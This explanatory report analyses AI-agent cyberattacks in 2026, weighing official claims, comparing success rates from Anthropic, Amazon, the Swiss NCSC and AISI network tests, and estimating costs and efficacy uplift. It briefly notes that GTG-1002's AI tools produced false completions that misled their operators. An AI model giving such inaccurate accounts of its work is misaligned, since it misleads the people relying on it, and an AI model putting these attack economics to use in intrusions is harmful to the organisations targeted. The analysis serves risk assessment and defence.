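Officials mostly attribute the autumn's attacks to neglected security. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations with old weaknesses that AI could now find. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI had not created new ways to attack, but attackers could now exploit at scale the flaws that organisations used to tolerate. TrendAI reached the same conclusion about Japan, where it thought the work of attacking "still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

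Most of the public evidence supports this. The Swiss, British and Indian agencies all described known flaws, weak passwords or poorly configured systems, and the NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. If so, frameworks have mainly increased the number of systems an attacker can try. An organisation with poor security that escaped a breach in 2024 is more likely to suffer one now, while an organisation with good security is not in much more danger than before.

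But the standard for being careful has also risen. When attackers took a month to exploit a new flaw, a company that installed fixes within two weeks was usually safe. The Swiss agency now wants critical fixes for internet-facing systems installed within 24 hours. A company that still takes two weeks is as careful as before, but a system like exploit_agent could attack it for 13 days longer than if it followed the agency's advice. Calling all such flaws "neglected basics" hides how much harder the basics have become, especially for organisations that must test fixes before installing them on systems that have to keep running.

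Schütz is right that agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw, but this is only mildly reassuring, because agents found a way into Zero Energy even though nobody had planted one.

Alternatively, sophisticated intrusion itself may now take less skill. Microsoft's case is the best evidence for this. The techniques were mostly familiar, but the operation recovered from failed logins, worked around a blocked connection and pursued several goals at once, which attackers previously needed experience to do well. Exploit_agent likewise automated the study of software fixes, which used to be specialist work. In both cases, the hard part was choosing the next step, and the software appears to have done much of that.

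Neither case shows that a beginner can now carry out a sophisticated intrusion. Somebody skilled probably built exploit_agent, and the unidentified operator in Microsoft's case might have been an expert who would have succeeded anyway. The most convincing evidence would be a person of known low skill using a downloaded framework to break into a well-maintained network. The attacker Amazon described, who compromised 600 firewalls, comes closest to that skill level but abandoned the better defended targets. Attackers had also used CyberStrikeAI in a campaign against the same make of firewall. This may have been the same campaign, so a framework may already have helped that attacker compromise so many firewalls.

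An earlier British warning put more emphasis on expertise. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, attributed the growing danger to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". He was discussing the discovery of hidden flaws, whereas most of the frameworks' known victims had flaws that were already public. Skill could become less important for exploiting flaws but remain important for finding them.

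The evidence up to early December therefore favours the officials' interpretation for most attacks. However, frameworks have probably lowered the skill needed for the middle of an intrusion, after the foothold and before the theft, because persistence and quick adaptation help most there. AI also made a large difference at that stage in the experiment by Yu and colleagues.

The officials' interpretation also depends on which models attackers have. In November the NCSC found no new capability in the frameworks, and its warning concerned what attackers were doing, often with cheap models. A week later, on 1 December, it responded to the Zero Energy results, which showed what the strongest models could do in a test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quoted the agency as calling those results "a significant step up in cyber capability". A framework is largely independent of the model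 that runs it, so an attacker who gets a better model can upgrade without building anything new. If open-weight models keep catching up as quickly as AISI estimated, the people who downloaded frameworks this autumn could be running much more capable agents by the middle of 2027.

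## What success rates across targets show

Attacks also become easier if a larger share of them succeed. The published success rates vary widely, but they measure such different things that they can't be compared. The GTG-1002 spies broke into about one in eight of their targets, agents broke into four of five Swiss organisations, and GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy network every time.

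### The public counts

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's Zero Energy, and that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

| Case | Successes | What the count covers | Who counted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | "A handful" of about 30 | Organisations | Anthropic | The exact number, and any work done without Claude |
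| FortiGate firewalls, early 2026 | More than 600 | Devices | Amazon | The number of firewalls tried |
| Switzerland, 26 November 2026 | 4 of 5 | Reported attacks | Swiss NCSC | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| Switzerland, 2 December 2026 | 3 of 10 | Reported attacks | Swiss NCSC | The same, and probably the small companies in the November count |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Runs on one simulated network | AISI | Other networks, and defenders who respond |
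| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Completed runs on the same network | AISI | The same, and the interrupted run |

We can't calculate the firewall attacker's success rate without knowing how many firewalls they tried. About 600 attempts worked, which would be 60% if they tried 1,000 firewalls but only 1% if they tried 60,000. The rate would also depend on whether a quick scan that found nothing counted as an attempt.

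The definition of success also varies. Amazon counted devices that gave the attacker a foothold, whereas an agent on Zero Energy had to take control of the research systems deep inside the network to succeed. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, all 20 testers without AI gained a foothold but only three reached an internal system, so their success rate was 100% by Amazon's standard and 15% by a stricter one.

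### How attacks get into the counts

An AI company sees the attempts made on its own service, so Anthropic has a better view of failures than most investigators. That is why its data on GTG-1002 includes the number of targets attempted, which is needed to calculate a success rate. But if an operator gave up on Claude and broke into a target by hand, Anthropic would probably have counted that target as a failure.

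Anthropic also cut the campaign short by banning the accounts. Some of the 30 attacks may have been unfinished, so the group might otherwise have entered more organisations. But Anthropic published this case because it was remarkable. Less capable groups that failed to enter any organisation are less likely to appear in a public report, so the typical success rate for attackers using Claude at the time could have been lower.

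A national agency mostly hears from organisations that noticed an attack and decided to report it. Both are more likely when the attack succeeds. Suppose AI agents attacked 100 Swiss organisations and broke into ten. If four of those ten reported the attack and only one of the other 90 did, the agency would publish a success rate of 80% (four of five reported attacks), when the true rate was 10%.

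Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but the change in the Swiss count suggests that uneven reporting can strongly distort success rates. The reported success rate fell from every attack to three in ten within eight days, and the attackers' real success rate is very unlikely to have fallen that fast. The first reports probably came from organisations that had been harmed, while the later count included more failed attacks.

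The Swiss NCSC wrote in its November notice that the growing use of agents was leading to attacks with "a correspondingly higher success rate". It published no success rate for attacks without agents, so its counts aren't enough to establish whether this is true.

AISI knows about every attempt in its laboratory tests, but it also chose the network, and that choice can decide the result. GPT-6 Astra always takes over the network AISI built, but AISI could presumably build another that the model always fails to enter. In Irregular's evaluation, Astra succeeded in every individual network attack test but never against fully hardened targets.

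### How much chance could explain

Even without these problems, most of the counts are too small to give a precise rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should include the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson interval is a version that works reasonably well for small samples. Its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96. When every attempt succeeds, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), so 12 successes in 12 runs give 12/15.84, or 76%. The simpler textbook formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, even though 12 runs can't prove that the model never fails.

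| Count | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, if the handful was 4 of 30 | 13% | 5–30% |
| Switzerland, November: 4 of 5 | 80% | 38–96% |
| Switzerland, December: 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |
| GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 | 100% | 74–100% |

The Wall Street Journal reported "as many as four" successes for GTG-1002, so the number could be lower. If there were two, the interval for the success rate would be about 2 to 21%.

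These intervals account only for chance. They are reliable only if the attempts are a fair sample of the attempts we care about, and they don't widen when the sample is unfair. In the imaginary Swiss example, the true rate of 10% lies far outside the interval of 38–96%. Collecting more reports in the same way wouldn't help. With 400 successes in 500 reported attacks, the interval would shrink to about 76–83%, and the true rate could still be 10%.

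The intervals also treat each attempt as independent. GTG-1002 used the same framework against all its targets, so one weakness in the framework could have caused many of the failures. Thirty such attempts provide less information than 30 attacks by unrelated groups, so the real uncertainty is wider than 5 to 30%.

The interval for Zero Energy estimates how often the same model would succeed if AISI ran it again on the same network. AISI tested only one network, so the interval doesn't cover others. If we count networks instead of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on one out of one, and the interval is 21 to 100%. Even that interval would be meaningful only if AISI had picked the network at random.

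### Why the rates don't form a trend

The success rates don't show that agents improved quickly, because each measures something different. The 13% from September 2025 is a share of organisations that spies chose as targets, the 80% from November 2026 is a share of attacks that somebody reported, and the 100% from December is a share of repeated runs in a laboratory.

Comparisons of success rates make more sense when only the model changes. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the Astra models succeeded every time, a gap far too large to attribute to chance. On AISI's easier range, The Last Ones, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and a newer version finished 6 of 10. The confidence intervals are 11–60% and 31–83%, so that improvement by itself could easily be due to chance.

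No government or company has published similar figures for real attacks, such as the share of attempts that succeeded each month against one kind of organisation. Even incomplete figures could show a trend, as long as organisations reported attacks in the same way throughout.

### Does a low success rate mean a small threat?

After Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign, Ars Technica asked of the saved labour, "what good is that when the success rate is so low?" The answer depends on how many targets the attackers can try. The expected number of intrusions is the number of targets multiplied by the success rate:

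- 30 targets at 13% give about 4 intrusions.
- 300 targets at 5% give 15 intrusions.

The second campaign fails against 95% of its targets but still produces almost four times as many victims as the first. If agents let a group attack ten times as many targets as the first campaign did, the group would have fewer victims only if its success rate fell below 1.3%.

Attackers using agents can have a lower success rate than a conventional team and still achieve more intrusions per person. Anthropic's Logan Graham estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people. GTG-1002's agents entered four of 30 targets. Suppose that a conventional team of ten could have entered eight. The team would have achieved 0.8 intrusions per person, while the single operator in Graham's estimate achieved four. That is five times as many per person at half the success rate, leaving aside the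 work of building the framework.

A high failure rate doesn't show whether the threat is small or large, because that also depends on the number of attempts, which is usually missing.

### Cost per success

The average cost of a success is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. Zorz reported a median cost of $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Every completed run succeeded, so the typical cost per success was the same as the typical cost per run.

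Against real targets, most attempts would probably fail. If each attempt still cost $168, a success would cost:

| Success rate | Attempts per success | Model fees per success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $168 |
| 13% | 7.5 | $1,260 |
| 5% | 20 | $3,360 |
| 1% | 100 | $16,800 |

Even $168 in model fees per attempt is low compared with what a ransom can bring in. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates what ransomware groups earned from small and medium-sized firms before AI made a difference. It assumes that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000, which comes to an average of $165,000 for each technically successful attack. One such success would cover the model fees for about 980 attempts.

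Attackers have other costs. Murray and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of each ransom goes to the ransomware supplier, and someone also has to negotiate the ransom and launder it. But model fees are so small by comparison that a low success rate is unlikely to make attacks unprofitable.

Human time may be a tighter limit. In Anthropic's example, an operator spent up to ten minutes reviewing a break-in. If every attempt, including the failures, needed ten minutes of review, each success would take about 75 minutes of review at a 13% success rate and almost 17 hours at a 1% rate. Attackers with low success rates therefore have a strong reason to automate the review.

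A cheap model can also cost less per success than a more capable one. AISI reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 per run. If it succeeded once in 140 attempts, that success would cost about $167, slightly less than the $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run that was certain to succeed.

### When more attempts don't help

If each attempt on a company had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give the agents a 64% chance of getting in at least once. But the success rate across companies would also be 5% if the agents relied on one particular flaw that 5% of companies have. They would then get into those companies on the first try and never get into the others, however many times they tried.

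Real targets are somewhere between these extremes. An agent might find something on its third run that it missed on the first two, as agents did on The Last Ones, but similar agents also tend to miss the same things. A company that has kept out 20 attacks by the same framework has learned less about its safety than it might think, because the next attacker may use a better model.

When attackers try each company only once, this kind of dependence makes the number of victims less predictable without changing the expected number. Among 300 companies that use the same software, there might be no victims in most months and 100 in the month when somebody finds a flaw in it.

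Attacking more targets can also lower the success rate. Failed attempts alert defenders, who may warn others or block the addresses the attacks come from. If the rate were 5% for the first 100 targets and then fell to 2% for the next 200, the campaign would produce nine intrusions instead of 15. GTG-1002 went after only about 30 organisations, but its sustained activity still got it noticed. If it had tried 300 with the same accounts, Anthropic might well have stopped it sooner. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines have no provider that can cut them off.

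Finally, some intrusions matter more than others. Murray and colleagues put the cost of a completed ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm at roughly $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so 15 of them would cost about $12 million. A single attack on a large company or a power supplier could cost more. The researchers also expect rare, very destructive attacks to account for a large part of total harm, and warn that experts find these hard to estimate. Financial cost also doesn't measure what an intrusion is worth to spies. Anthropic said that the few targets GTG-1002 breached included major technology companies and government agencies, and access to one such agency may be worth more to a foreign state than access to hundreds of small firms.

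### The missing comparison

Whether AI raised GTG-1002's success rate depends on how many of the same 30 organisations the group would have broken into without it. AI doubled the success rate if that number is two and halved it if it is eight. Nobody can rerun the campaign, so the next best evidence would be a published success rate for similar attacks without AI.

Success rates across targets are scarce because failed attacks rarely become public. Murray and colleagues therefore built their baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms by estimating the chance of success at each of nine steps, such as getting in, moving through the network and removing data. Multiplying these chances gave a 6.4% chance of completing an attack. They assumed a ten-person group makes 200 attempts a year, which would result in about 13 complete attacks.

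The 6.4% and GTG-1002's 13% measure different kinds of success against different targets. The ransomware group has to both steal the data and encrypt it, while Anthropic counted intrusions by spies. Comparing the two rates therefore can't show that AI doubled the success rate.

The figure of 200 attempts is also uncertain. The researchers derived three rough numbers, 150, 350 and 400, and gave most weight to the first, which they based on how much work a group could handle. They calculated the other two from the number of successes by assuming that about 10% of attacks succeed. This was a reasonable way to fill a gap, but it makes the estimate of attempts depend partly on a guess about the success rate.

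Professional testers should be a better source, since they know when they have failed. The US agency CISA tests organisations' security and publishes percentages for the methods its testers used. Its *FY21 RVA Results* covers 112 assessments in the 2021 financial year. It describes the percentages as success rates and gives 51.5% for getting in with valid accounts (working usernames and passwords).

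The eight percentages for ways of getting in are probably shares of 136 successful entries rather than success rates. If so, they show how the testers got in when they succeeded, but not how often they failed. The percentages add up to 100%, and each matches a whole number out of 136. The smallest, 0.7%, would be less than one of the 112 assessments.

The following year's figures raise the same doubt. The Record reported that emails with deceptive links were "successful 33% of the time", and that security systems blocked 13% of such attempts at the edge of the network and 78% of links or attachments on the device. If the messages had to pass both barriers in turn, only about 19% got through, so it's hard to see how 33% could have succeeded. CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) covers 145 assessments and again calls its percentages success rates, so they need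 the same caution.

Even a correct average for human testers would hide a lot of variation. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* that two simulated attacks by CISA turned out very differently because of the target organisations' security. A fair comparison between agents and people would have to use the same targets.

### Estimates of efficacy uplift

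Murray and colleagues call the comparison that is missing here "efficacy uplift" and define it as:

efficacy uplift = expected probability of success with AI ÷ expected probability of success without AI

The effect of AI on success rates can be measured by dividing the success rate with AI by the rate without it. A value of 2 means that AI doubles the chance of success, and a value below 1 means that AI lowers it. A separate measure, "volume uplift", is the number of attacks with AI divided by the number without it, where the number of attacks is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. Multiplying the two ratios gives the change in the expected number of successful attacks. If AI triples the number of attacks and cuts the success rate by a third, the expected number of successful attacks doubles.

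Because an attack has to succeed at every step, small improvements at each step can greatly raise the overall success rate. An attack with nine steps that each work 74% of the time succeeds about 7% of the time. If AI raised each step to 80%, the overall rate would roughly double, to about 13%. But if one step stayed nearly impossible, improving the other eight would barely raise the overall rate.

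The researchers modelled nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They estimated the effect of the best AI of October 2025, which they represented by scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench, a set of real software flaws. They also considered a future AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. Today's best models are probably closer to that future AI than to the best AI of October 2025.

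With the AI of 2025, the estimated chance of success rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It didn't rise for small groups that buy passwords and steal data, or for top-level espionage. The espionage estimates rest on the assumption that AI tools would mislead skilled operators and slow them down. GTG-1002's false completions are a real example of that, although they don't show that the group would have done better without Claude. Part of the predicted decline may also be an artefact of using narrower ranges for the estimates with AI than for the baseline, which can lower the average.

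For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, multiplying the most likely values for each step gives a success rate of about 11% with the AI of 2025 and 14% with the future AI, or roughly 1.7 and 2.2 times the baseline of 6.4%. This is only a rough check, because the most likely values don't combine into a proper average. The researchers therefore sampled from the whole range of estimates for each step. These ranges were very wide. With the AI of 2025, for example, estimates of the chance of getting into the network ranged from 18% to 93%.

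All of these figures are judgements rather than measurements. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, and they assessed only the scenario with small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates by playing five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. Where the model and the human experts assessed the same attack, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. One human expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the baseline, which the expert seems to have overlooked.

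Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the general findings deserve some caution too. In their model, more attempts per attacker was never the main reason that harm increased, because the simulated experts predicted that attackers would lack infrastructure and fear the police. The attacks of autumn 2026 suggest that the model underestimated how much agents would increase the number of attempts. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones in the model, or the reverse, which fits the mixed results of the experiments with people.

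Only an experiment can measure efficacy uplift directly, and the one by Yu and colleagues comes closest. Its random assignment and shared network rule out selection and the choice of target as explanations. The success rate for reaching an internal system was 65% with AI (interval 43–82%) and 15% without it (5–36%), an efficacy uplift of 4.3. The two intervals don't overlap, but the size of the uplift is much less certain, and anything from about 1.5 to 13 would fit the results.

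In the same experiment, the uplift for gaining a foothold was 1, because everyone succeeded with or without AI. A single number for how much AI improves attackers' chances would therefore be misleading even for one network, because the improvement depends on which step stopped attackers without AI. A network with stronger outer defences and weaker inner ones might have produced the opposite pattern.
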